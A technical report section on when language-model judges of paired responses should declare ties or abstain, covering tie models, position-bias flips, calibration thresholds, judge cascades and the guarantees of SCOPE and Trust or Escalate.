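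Suppose readers are evenly split between two poems for a retirement card, one teasing and one sentimental. Hardly anyone finds them equally good, so a tie would misdescribe their opinions. A judge that reports probabilities can answer 0.5 and need not abstain, but a judge that can only pick a winner or abstain should abstain, because either pick would disagree with half the readers. A stronger judge would do no better without knowing who will receive the card.

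Suppose a judge compares two long proofs of the same lemma. One contains an invalid step, but the judge cannot verify either proof. A right answer exists, but the judge cannot identify it, so it should abstain rather than declare a tie. A better judge or a proof checker could settle the question.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give an example with strong points on both sides. A user asks how to get to campus. One response suggests walking or taking the bus and compares the two, while the other briefly recommends a single option. The rubric rewards the first for naming two options and mentioning cost, and the second for choosing one option and using at most twelve words. The first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another. The rubric allows both sets, so the judge should abstain. Even a better judge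 could not work out the missing weights, so the rubric's author has to supply them.

Statisticians call uncertainty irreducible, or aleatoric, when it would remain even if the judge knew everything relevant about the pair. Uncertainty that comes from the judge's own lack of knowledge is reducible, or epistemic. Let q be the share of people who prefer the first response. If the judge is unsure of q, its preference probability p is the average of the values it considers possible. The variance of a single person's label then has two parts:

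p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q.

The average of q(1 − q) is the irreducible part, and the variance of q is the reducible part. For the poems, the judge knows that q is 0.5, so the total variance of 0.25 is all irreducible. If every competent reader would prefer the valid proof, then q for the proofs is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the 0.25 is all reducible. The preference probability is 0.5 in both cases, but escalation can help only with the proofs.

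Human votes can also look like a tie because there are too few of them. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates that about 2.63/δ² votes give a 90% chance of detecting a vote share that differs from one half by δ, at the usual 5% significance level. For a 56/44 split, that is about 730 votes. Lee's calculation compares two models over many prompts, but the same arithmetic applies when many people judge one pair. A three-to-two split among five votes is therefore almost no evidence that the responses are equal.

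### Adding ties to the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes, so it gives 0.5 both for equal responses and for responses that divide opinion. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) each extended it by adding a tie as a third outcome. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes both extensions and uses them to train policies on tied pairs. In the formulas below, d is the score difference r_a − r_b.

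Rao and Kupper assumed that judges cannot perceive small differences. The judge perceives d plus some random noise, and declares a tie if the result lies between −a and a. This gives

P(A wins) = sigmoid(d − a),

P(B wins) = sigmoid(−d − a),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Setting a = 0 restores the Bradley-Terry model. If a = 1 and the responses have equal scores, each wins with probability 0.27 and they tie with probability 0.46. If A leads by 2, it wins with probability 0.73, B wins with probability 0.05, and the tie probability falls to 0.22.

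Davidson instead required that ties leave the odds between the two responses unchanged, so that P(A wins) / P(B wins) is always e^d. The probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The result is

P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν),

P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν),

where ν sets how common ties are, and ν = 0 restores Bradley-Terry. With ν = 0.86, the two models agree on equal responses but differ as the gap grows:

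| Score difference d | Tie probability, Rao-Kupper (a = 1) | Tie probability, Davidson (ν = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The choice of tie model matters when ties are discarded and a margin is calculated from the remaining verdicts. Under Davidson's model, the log-odds of those verdicts equal the true difference, d. Under Rao-Kupper with a = 1, a true difference of 2 produces log-odds of about 2.7, so the calculated margin is too large.

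Neither model represents ignorance, because each makes the chance of a tie depend only on d and a fixed constant. Suppose the valid proof leads by 4, but the judge has no idea which proof is valid. Averaging the Rao-Kupper probabilities over d = 4 and d = −4 gives each proof a 48% chance of winning and leaves 4% for a tie. When a = 1, no single value of d gives these probabilities, because equal chances of winning require d = 0, where the chance of a tie is 46%. Lowering a to about 0.08 would fit them, but it would also make ties rare between responses that are equal.

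To express ignorance, the judge must report its uncertainty about d, for example with the score intervals described in the previous section, or have a separate option to abstain. Even the probabilities of all three outcomes are not enough. If half of readers strongly prefer one poem and half strongly prefer the other, the poems produce the same result as the proofs, 48% wins for each and 4% ties, but a stronger judge would help only with the proofs.

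### Ties that come from the scoring scale

A judge that scores responses separately produces a tie whenever two scores coincide, even if it could tell the responses apart when comparing them side by side. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored responses to 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about twenty different values, and 66.5% of the comparisons between responses to the same prompt were ties, versus 16.1% under the reference labels.

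Landesberg then showed the judge both responses together for 7,000 pairs, still allowing ties. Separate scores had tied 59.8% of these pairs, while direct comparison tied 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were equal although one response was better according to the reference. Direct comparison chose that response in 78.5% of those pairs, and its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the reference gap was small to 94.1% when it was large. Most of the score ties therefore came from a coarse scale, not from equal quality or a judge that could not tell the responses apart.

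However, direct comparison may produce too few ties. Landesberg's counts imply that at least 500 or so of the 7,000 pairs were ties in the reference, but the judge declared only about 270 ties, so it must have picked a winner in roughly 250 or more of the reference ties.

Such winners can be unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two strong responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. For each judge, the figure exceeded 20% on eight tasks. When the judges scored the responses separately, the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and neither judge scored one set of responses significantly higher than the other.

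These findings are compatible with Landesberg's. Most of the 29 tasks had a stable winner despite the tiny score gaps, with a median flip rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Scores averaged above 9, which leaves little room on a ten-point scale to separate good responses. When two responses get the same score, a stable winner suggests that the scale is too coarse, while a winner that keeps changing suggests that the judge has no firm preference. The sample is small, though, and Yagubyan randomized the order of the responses, so some of the flips may be due to position.

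### How judges use a tie option

Judges that can declare a tie do not always do so when two answers are equally good. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash on pairs in which one response displayed sources or citations. In a control test with two identical responses, Claude and DeepSeek declared a tie every time. When the only difference was an added citation block, GPT-5.5 preferred the response with the block in 85.8% of comparisons. Prompts that told the judges to ignore citation display removed this preference, but some also made the judges declare ties between responses of different quality.

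Zhao and colleagues distinguish three meanings of a tie. A tie is correct when both responses have the same content. It may be a calibrated sign of how close the responses are on borderline pairs, where human annotators also mostly chose a tie. It loses information when annotators agreed that one response was better. In one such pair, both responses correctly say that descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico, and both mention a group called the Mascogos, but only one explains the group's link to the Black Seminoles.

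The table gives the share of ties for GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek, in that order:

| Instruction to the judge | Borderline pairs | Pairs with a real gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better response | 32.2%, 51.5%, 70.0% | 0%, 0%, 0.5% |
| Put correctness first, then supporting detail | 99.0%, 98.5%, 99.0% | 1.0%, 28.5%, 21.0% |
| Tie if both final answers are correct | 100%, 100%, 99.5% | 98.0%, 89.0%, 85.0% |

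The high tie rates under the strictest prompt mostly reflect the judges following its instruction to disregard supporting detail. The correctness-first prompt provides better evidence that the judges became less able to tell responses apart, because it allowed them to use supporting detail to break a tie. Counted by pair, Claude tied 42% of the pairs with a real gap under that prompt, and only 12% of those ties matched a tie by the annotators.

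A two-step procedure avoided most of the loss. The judge first reduced each response to a record of its claims and supporting steps, without the citation display, and then compared the records. With this procedure, the three judges chose the better response in 97% to 100% of comparisons, at five to six times the cost. The first step already lists missing support, so much of the judging may happen there.

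Prompts also had a large effect in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), where five judges made no selection on 71% to 84% of 1,000 comparisons under one prompt and on 82% to 94% under another. A judge's tie rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the prompt.

### How judges use options to withhold a verdict

A judge that can choose only a win, a loss or a tie cannot report that the criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues added separate labels for equal and underdetermined pairs. They told the judges which response was better on each of five criteria, so the judges did not have to assess the responses themselves. A response could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The prompt did not allow the judges to weight the criteria or count how many each response won.

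Six open models, running without extended reasoning, labelled all 2,566 clear wins and all 289 equal pairs correctly. On 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. In all 577 cases where a model picked the same response in both orders, it picked the one that won more criteria.

When the criteria were already scored, reasoning almost eliminated the error of naming a winner when criteria conflict. Three models made 2 mistakes in 9,720 judgements on conflicting pairs. Reasoning helped much less when the judges also had to assess the text. On real responses where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, four reasoning models named a winner in 36% to 86% of cases. A judge that applies an abstention rule correctly to given scores may still name a winner when it should abstain, because it scores the criteria differently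 from people.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found a similar tendency in fact-checking. The judges assessed single claims rather than pairs of responses, and could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. More evidence can settle an insufficient case, but in a conflicting case the judge already has both sides. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, four models gave a one-sided verdict in 21% to 48% of cases when the prompt explained the "conflicting" label at length with three examples, and in 59% to 64% when it only named the labels with a brief gloss. On 35 claims with insufficient evidence, the models gave a one-sided verdict in 9% to 29% of cases under the detailed prompt.

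Failure to notice the conflict explains only some of these verdicts. Xu asked the same models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. The models could often recognize a reason to withhold a verdict but gave one anyway. The true error rate is less certain, because people also disagree about which evidence conflicts. When two reviewers relabelled 20 claims, one marked three as conflicting and the other marked two different ones.

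Judges sometimes use an explicit "not applicable" option. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had multimodal models score single responses to questions about images. In many of the tests, they removed or replaced the image or the question. When the models could answer N/A, GPT-5 mini did so on 17.2% of samples, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 26.1%, and LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained to evaluate, on 6.5%. GPT-5 mini still scored some samples with a missing input, and it lowered those scores by only 15% of the possible reduction on average.

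In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), most abstentions by language-model judges came from one set of dialogues, and nearly all of those concerned a single criterion, how well the dialogue recovered from errors. Different judges largely abstained on the same items, so the abstentions were not random. This may be because some dialogues contained no errors to recover from. The criterion would not apply to those dialogues, and a better judge would abstain too.

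### Does an order flip mean that the pair is close?

Many judges have no abstention option, so developers often query them with the responses in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as a sign of indecision. By the formula for position bias in the previous section, the verdicts contradict each other exactly when the unbiased margin m is smaller in magnitude than the position bias b. With b = 0.5, a contradiction means that the judge's preference probability without the bias would be between 38% and 62%, so the judge rates the two responses as close. With b = 3, a contradiction only places that probability between 5% and 95%.

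Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, compared flips with human ratings. Six models judged pairs of reading passages, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and pairs of graded student essays. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after the swap on 66% of passage pairs in the quarter with the smallest gap in human ratings, and on 96% in the quarter with the largest gap. All six models were more consistent on pairs with larger gaps, in both collections. Yu and colleagues, who count contradictory verdicts as ties, likewise found more of these ties when the relevance of two passages was harder to tell apart.

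Brocai and Becker argue that reversed verdicts on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict barely changes the evidence when the two texts are nearly equal, but changes it a lot when they are far apart. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of passage pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their final rankings correlated about equally well with the human ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across the twelve combinations of model and collection, ranking quality correlated at 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs and at 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

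This is reassuring for a ranking of 200 texts, where errors on close pairs can average out over many comparisons. It is less reassuring for a policy update with four responses and six pairs, where one wrong verdict changes the win shares considerably. The flips are also often systematic. When GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself on the reading passages, it chose the first text 97% of the time. Asking in only one order would therefore favor the first response in close comparisons.

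*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to conflict with this. Four judges compared summaries of nearly equal length for 200 newspaper articles and had to pick a winner. Depending on the judge and the prompt layout, 24% to 53% of verdicts flipped when the order of the summaries changed. The judges usually favored whichever summary was next to the article, so moving the article could reverse the bias. The summaries in pairs with flipped verdicts were barely more similar to each other than those in other pairs, with an average embedding similarity of 0.876 against 0.868.

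However, two summaries with nearly identical text can differ in quality, since one may contain a wrong figure. Almost all the pairs were also very similar, which left little room for a trend to appear. Zarei and colleagues themselves suggest that judges choose by position when they detect little difference in quality, which agrees with Brocai and Becker's account.

An explicit "Equal" option gave clearer information than flips did. When Zarei and colleagues combined it with a prompt that had judges reflect on each criterion, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%, even when pairs called equal in only one order counted as disagreements. Similarity also set pairs called equal in both orders apart much more clearly than it did flipped pairs. The study calls an "Equal" verdict in both orders "stable abstention", but in this report's terms it is a tie, because the judge has given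 a verdict of equality.

A flip, where the judge changes its preference when the two responses swap positions, does not establish that the responses are equal. It shows that the judge's preference was weak relative to its position bias, and a judge may also flip when comparing two proofs it cannot follow. Some flips are plain errors. Among the pairs farthest apart in the human ratings, GPT-5.4-mini still contradicted itself on 4% of the reading-passage pairs and 16% of the essay pairs. Some training methods score every flip as a tie, but it is safer to record an abstention unless there is separate evidence of equality, such as an "Equal" verdict in both orders or agreement among human annotators.

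## Choosing when the judge should abstain

A judge is rarely certain about a comparison, so a rule for abstaining needs a confidence cut-off. The best cut-off depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict. C. K. Chow analysed how to choose it in 1970, for machines that read printed characters and could reject the ones they failed to recognise.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, a right verdict costs nothing, and an abstention costs d. If the judge is right with probability c, giving a verdict costs 1 − c on average. The judge should therefore give a verdict when 1 − c is at most d, or

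c ≥ 1 − d.

With d = 0.2, the judge must be at least 80% confident to pick a response, which requires a margin of at least 1.39 in either direction. Confidence is never below 50%, so the judge never abstains if d is 0.5 or more.

The abstention cost d is easiest to set when a person reviews every case on which the judge abstains. If a review costs $2, the reviewer is always right, and a wrong verdict costs $20, then d = 2/20 = 0.1, and the judge needs 90% confidence to give a verdict. In training, d also depends on how a missing verdict affects the policy update.

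Chow's rule needs calibrated confidence because it compares c with a threshold set by d, the loss from abstaining. In the earlier twenty-comparison example, the judge with two confidence levels was right 80% of the time when it reported 0.9. With d = 0.15, the rule accepts those verdicts because 0.9 is above 1 − d = 0.85. But 20% of them are wrong, so accepting them gives an average loss of 0.20 per verdict, compared with 0.15 for abstaining.

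Real judges can be much less accurate than their probabilities imply. Badshah and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a verdict when the judge's token probability is at least 0.9. If the judges were calibrated, at most 10% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong, but the error rate was above 10% in eleven of twelve combinations of judge and benchmark. On MT-Bench, the rule accepted Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on 91% of pairs, and 25% of those verdicts were wrong.

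### Coverage and selective risk

If a judge's confidence scores are miscalibrated but still rank its verdicts usefully by reliability, one can use labelled comparisons to choose the cut-off below which it abstains. Each cut-off has a coverage, the share of comparisons on which the judge gives a verdict, and a selective risk, the error rate among those verdicts. Lowering the cut-off raises coverage and usually selective risk too, because the judge is less confident in the added verdicts.

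Suppose a judge has compared 100 labelled pairs, and we sort its verdicts from most to least confident. The table shows what happens as we lower the confidence cut-off to accept 20 more verdicts at a time. The penalty is 1 for each error plus 0.25 for each abstention.

| Coverage | Errors in the 20 added verdicts | Selective risk | Total cost at d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 5.0% | 21 |
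| 40% | 2 | 7.5% | 18 |
| 60% | 4 | 11.7% | 17 |
| 80% | 6 | 16.3% | 18 |
| 100% | 9 | 22.0% | 22 |

Chow's rule gives 60% coverage, where the loss is lowest. The next 20 verdicts have an error rate of 30%, so abstaining on them results in a lower loss than accepting them. By contrast, a 25% limit on selective risk would admit all 100 verdicts, although the judge does little better than guessing on the last 20. This is because a risk target limits only the average error rate, so low error rates on confident verdicts can offset high ones on uncertain verdicts. Chow's rule instead limits the error rate of the least certain verdict accepted.

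The methods below all use risk targets. A risk target requires only labelled comparisons and a confidence score that tends to be higher for correct verdicts. It doesn't require an estimate of d or calibrated probabilities.

### Why a tuned threshold misses its target

A threshold can meet a 10% error target in a labelled sample but miss it on new comparisons, because the error rate among accepted verdicts in the sample differs from the true rate by chance. If the true rate at some threshold is 13%, a sample of 100 accepted verdicts will still contain 10 or fewer errors about 23% of the time. Searching many thresholds for the loosest one that meets the target in the sample makes the problem worse, because the search tends to select thresholds whose sample error rate is below the true rate by chance.

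*Trust or Escalate*, discussed below, tested thresholds tuned in this way, using GPT-4 as the judge and 1,000 random splits of the data. The thresholds met their target on the test data in only 48% to 57% of splits, depending on the dataset. This is roughly the rate to expect if tuned thresholds land near the target and fall on either side of it by chance.

Tuned thresholds can often exceed the target error rate and still exceed it only slightly on average. In Badshah and colleagues' tests with a 10% target, the average error rate was above the target in all twelve combinations, but by no more than 0.4 percentage points in nine of them. The highest average was 12.4%, for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench. These averages don't show how far a single threshold could exceed the target, which someone who calibrates a judge only once needs to know.

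### Testing thresholds in sequence

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, introduced a procedure for language-model judges that limits the chance of missing the target. The user chooses a maximum error rate α and a probability δ of exceeding it. For each threshold, the procedure counts the accepted calibration pairs, n, and the errors among them, k. It then calculates the highest true error rate that is still compatible with so few errors:

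R⁺ = the largest R for which P(at most k errors in n verdicts) ≥ δ, when each verdict is wrong with probability R.

A threshold passes if R⁺ is at most α. With α = δ = 0.1, a threshold with no errors needs at least 22 accepted pairs to pass, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one with too high an error rate passes by luck. Jung and colleagues avoid this with fixed-sequence testing, which starts at the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones in a fixed order, and stops at the first failure. The last threshold that passed becomes the cut-off. The search can end at a threshold whose true error rate is above α only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test. The chance of that is at most δ, so no correction for the number of tests is needed.

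The guarantee holds even if higher confidence does not always mean fewer errors. Jung et al. justify the fixed order by observing that risk tends to rise as the threshold falls, but a poor ordering can reduce only coverage. If some very confident verdicts are wrong, the search stops early and the judge abstains on pairs it could have handled.

Coverage therefore depends on the confidence score, which is why the study introduced the simulated annotators described earlier. The original version averages the judge's probabilities over five sets of example judgements instead of counting votes, which gives a finer score. For GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of responses to general instructions, this version reduced the expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723.

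Most of that improvement does not come from imitating people, because it remained when the researchers gave the example judgements random labels (calibration error 0.113, AUROC 0.705). Varying the prompt apparently reveals which verdicts are fragile, whatever labels the examples have. Real labels mattered more on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, where they lowered the calibration error from 0.079 to 0.039.

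### Cascades from cheap to strong judges

When a cheap judge abstains, a stronger judge can take over the comparison. Jung and colleagues built a cascade in which Mistral-7B judges each pair first, GPT-3.5 judges the pairs on which Mistral abstains, and GPT-4 judges those on which GPT-3.5 abstains. If GPT-4 also abstains, the cascade gives no verdict.

Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the pairs that the earlier judges left undecided. With three judges, each threshold is set so that the judge's error rate has at most a δ/3 chance of exceeding α. The chance that any of the three error rates exceeds α is then at most δ. If none does, the cascade's error rate is also at most α, because it is a weighted average of the judges' error rates.

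The researchers used 500 calibration pairs and δ = 0.1. The target was 90% agreement with people on TL;DR and 85% on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. In the table, success means that agreement on the test data met the target.

| Method | TL;DR: coverage | TL;DR: success | Chatbot Arena: coverage | Chatbot Arena: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on every pair | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
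| GPT-4, stated target used as the confidence threshold | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold tuned on held-out data | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with sequential tests | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The cascade met its target about twice as often as GPT-4 with a tuned threshold, at similar coverage. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts on Chatbot Arena, but 43.5% on TL;DR, where the target was stricter.

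Whether a cascade saves money depends on how it scores confidence. Simulating five annotators takes five calls to each judge, and at the 85% target the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated annotator and an 80% target, it cost 0.22 times as much and covered 77.6% of pairs. A cascade without GPT-4 cost 0.13 times as much and covered 68.3%. It agreed with people on 80.3% of the pairs it judged, while GPT-4 agreed with them on 77.8% of all pairs. Weak judges can replace a strong one if it is acceptable to leave about a third of pairs undecided.

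The cascade tended to abstain on pairs where people disagreed more. Three to five annotators labelled each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority when the cascade gave a verdict, compared with 82% when it abstained. Abstentions were not significantly related to the responses' relative length or shared wording. Annotators still reached a clear majority on most of the pairs where the cascade abstained, so many abstentions reflect the judges' limits rather than a split in human opinion.

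### SCOPE's error budget

SCOPE, the method for which Badshah and colleagues developed the two-order entropy score, uses a simpler test. It adds up (error − α) over all accepted calibration pairs, where error is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and takes the loosest threshold at which

sum of (error − α) ≤ −1.

At α = 0.10, each correct verdict lowers the sum by 0.1 and each wrong one raises it by 0.9. With k errors among n accepted pairs, the sum is k − 0.1n, so the condition becomes n ≥ 10(k + 1). A threshold with no errors needs 10 accepted pairs, and one with 20 errors needs 210, an observed error rate of 9.5%. The −1 allows for one unseen pair, which can add at most 0.9 to the sum. Without it, 200 pairs would be enough for 20 errors. If no threshold meets the condition, the judge abstains on every pair.

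The next table shows how many accepted calibration pairs each method needs at a 10% target. The last column uses Jung and colleagues' test with δ = 0.1.

| Errors among accepted pairs | Tuned threshold | SCOPE | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 22 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 91 |
| 20 | 200 | 210 | about 270 |

SCOPE requires little more than a tuned threshold because it is designed to control the average error rate over many calibration sets. The sequential test is stricter because it is designed to keep the error rate below the target in at least 90% of calibration sets.

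Badshah and colleagues calibrated SCOPE on half of the pairs from each benchmark, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times. At the 10% target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every combination. Coverage varied much more:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
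| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

Coverage on RewardBench was high mostly because the judges were already accurate. With two-order queries, the 32B judge was wrong on 10.6% of all pairs, so it had to abstain on very few to bring its error rate below 10%. On MT-Bench, the same judge was wrong on 21.6% and had to abstain on half the pairs. Tightening the target to 5% cut coverage on MT-Bench to 1.8% for the 7B judge and 7.2% for Llama-3.1-70B, which would leave a training run with almost no comparisons.

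SCOPE also covered more pairs than tuned thresholds did in ten of the twelve combinations, up to 2.4 times as many. The gain must come from asking about each pair in both orders, since the tuned thresholds in this comparison used token probability from a single query. The calibration rule cannot explain it, because with the same confidence scores, requiring a sum of −1 instead of 0 can only tighten the threshold.

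### A gap in SCOPE's guarantee

Badshah and colleagues state a theorem that SCOPE's average error rate is at most α whenever the calibration pairs and the new pair are exchangeable. Pairs are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change their joint probability distribution, as with independent random draws from one source. The proof holds the threshold fixed while treating the new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs. But SCOPE calculates the threshold from the calibration pairs alone, so swapping the new pair with one of them could change the threshold.

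A simple case contradicts the theorem. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. No threshold can then bring its error rate below 20%, so at α = 0.10 a valid method would have to abstain on everything. SCOPE accepts some verdicts whenever the ten most confident calibration pairs are all right, which happens with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The verdicts it accepts on new pairs are still wrong 20% of the time.

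Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, explains why this problem arises. The usual proof works for losses that can only fall as the threshold gets stricter. Selective risk is different, because a stricter threshold can remove right verdicts and leave the wrong ones. Angelopoulos derives a bound for the plain tuned threshold, with an extra term for how much the threshold depends on any single calibration pair:

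2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1).

Here n is the number of calibration pairs, and K is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking by which the threshold moves when one pair is left out. With α = 0.1, 1,000 calibration pairs and an average K of 5, the term is 0.009. It counts excess errors per comparison, including those on which the judge abstains. At 50% coverage, the error rate among accepted verdicts could therefore be up to 11.8%. (Angelopoulos's corollary omits the division by coverage, although the proof requires it.)

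K tends to be small when confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones well, because the error rate then crosses the target at one clear point. This fits the experiments, where SCOPE's error rate stayed just below 10% with judges whose AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.82. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) prove a more general result in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*. For any bounded loss and a grid of m thresholds, the excess over the target is at most proportional to √(log m / n), so a larger calibration set and a coarser grid both lower the bound. SCOPE's measured error rates are good evidence that it works for these judges and benchmarks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee similar rates for a judge whose confidence is uninformative.

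### Learning a better confidence score

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sequential tests and cascade of *Trust or Escalate* but trains a small neural network to produce the confidence score. The network's inputs are the judge's preference probabilities under different sets of example judgements. It learns to score pairs where the judge agreed with people higher than pairs where the judge disagreed, by at least a margin. Training also adjusts this margin, because a wider margin separates the two groups more clearly but is harder to achieve on noisy data.

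The learned score discriminated better than simulated annotators for every judge and dataset in the main comparison. With Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, its AUROC was 0.667, compared with 0.582 for simulated annotators. The table shows a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B with a target of 85% agreement and δ = 0.1. HH-RLHF is a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

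| Dataset | Simulated annotators: coverage | Simulated annotators: success | Learned score: coverage | Learned score: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

The learned score improved coverage and success in every case, but two of the four success rates remained well below the nominal 90%. In a second cascade, which began with Mistral-7B, all four success rates were between 43% and 82%.

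Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence scores that rank verdicts badly, but the argument for fixed-sequence testing shows that a bad ranking should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. With token probability as the score, the first cascade gave verdicts on 58.6% of HH-RLHF pairs and missed the target in all 1,000 random splits. Chance variation in the test data cannot explain this. The calibration and test pairs may have differed systematically, or the search may have continued past a failed test. Until someone identifies the cause, a nominal guarantee needs checking on fresh labelled data.

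The learned score also needs about 3,000 training examples for each dataset. Its inputs cover every non-empty subset of five examples from each of five annotators, so each comparison takes 155 queries to a judge, against five for simulated annotators and two for SCOPE. That many queries would be hard to justify inside a training loop.

### Retrieving evidence before abstaining

When a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, looking the fact up may help more than asking a stronger judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this with judges that decide whether a single answer to a factual question is correct. The judge first relies on its own knowledge. If it is not confident enough, it reads the top three web search results and judges again, and it abstains if it is still unsure. Each step has its own confidence threshold.

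With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a 20% limit on errors, search results raised coverage from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The observed error rate was 18% on both. However, search results made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of questions, depending on the dataset.

Part of the gain on HotpotQA came from the change of prompt. With the second prompt but no search results, coverage still rose from 5% to 57%. Asking the judge to check its first verdict, also without new evidence, raised coverage only to 7%. The search results account for the last 17 points, so the study's figures do not support its claim that retrieval produced nearly all of the improvement.

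The guarantee also doesn't cover the thresholds the method uses. The proof applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches a grid for the pair with the most coverage. When the researchers corrected for this search, coverage fell from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. That correction is too severe, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers. Without it, the method still stayed within its limit on average on all four datasets.

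Retrieval should also help with comparisons that depend on a fact, such as which of two answers names the right actor. It would not help with the two retirement-card poems in the previous section. No experiment here tested retrieval on pairs.

### What the guarantees cover

Even when they work as intended, the methods give different guarantees. *Trust or Escalate* gives a high-probability bound, meaning that at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets lead to thresholds with a true error rate of at most α. SCOPE is designed to bound the average error rate across calibration sets. If half of all calibration sets led to an error rate of 5% and the other half to 15%, with equal coverage, the average would meet a 10% target, but a user with one calibration set could have an error rate of 15%.

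Both bounds concern error rates over the whole mix of comparisons, not for each prompt or topic. Suppose 80% of accepted verdicts concern everyday advice and 5% of those are wrong, while the other 20% concern mathematical proofs and 30% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 10%, but a policy trained on these verdicts would get poor feedback on proofs. A separate threshold for each topic would fix this but would require labelled pairs for each topic.

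Errors can also cluster within a prompt. In a group of four responses, each response appears in three of the six comparisons, so a judge that misreads one response can give three wrong verdicts. If the calibration data contain several pairs per prompt, they therefore provide less information than the same number of independent pairs, and the sequential test's bound is too optimistic. Using one randomly chosen pair per prompt avoids this problem but requires labels for more prompts.

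Finally, the new comparisons must resemble the calibration pairs. Jung and colleagues tested a modest departure from this condition by calibrating on responses from one set of chatbots and testing on responses from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs. But both sets came from Chatbot Arena, and neither had changed in response to the judge, as a policy does during training.

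### Human ties

Badshah and colleagues left out pairs that people had rated as ties, so their experiments do not show whether SCOPE's judges abstain on equal responses or confidently pick one. Landesberg's results with GPT-5 in the previous section suggest that judges often pick one.

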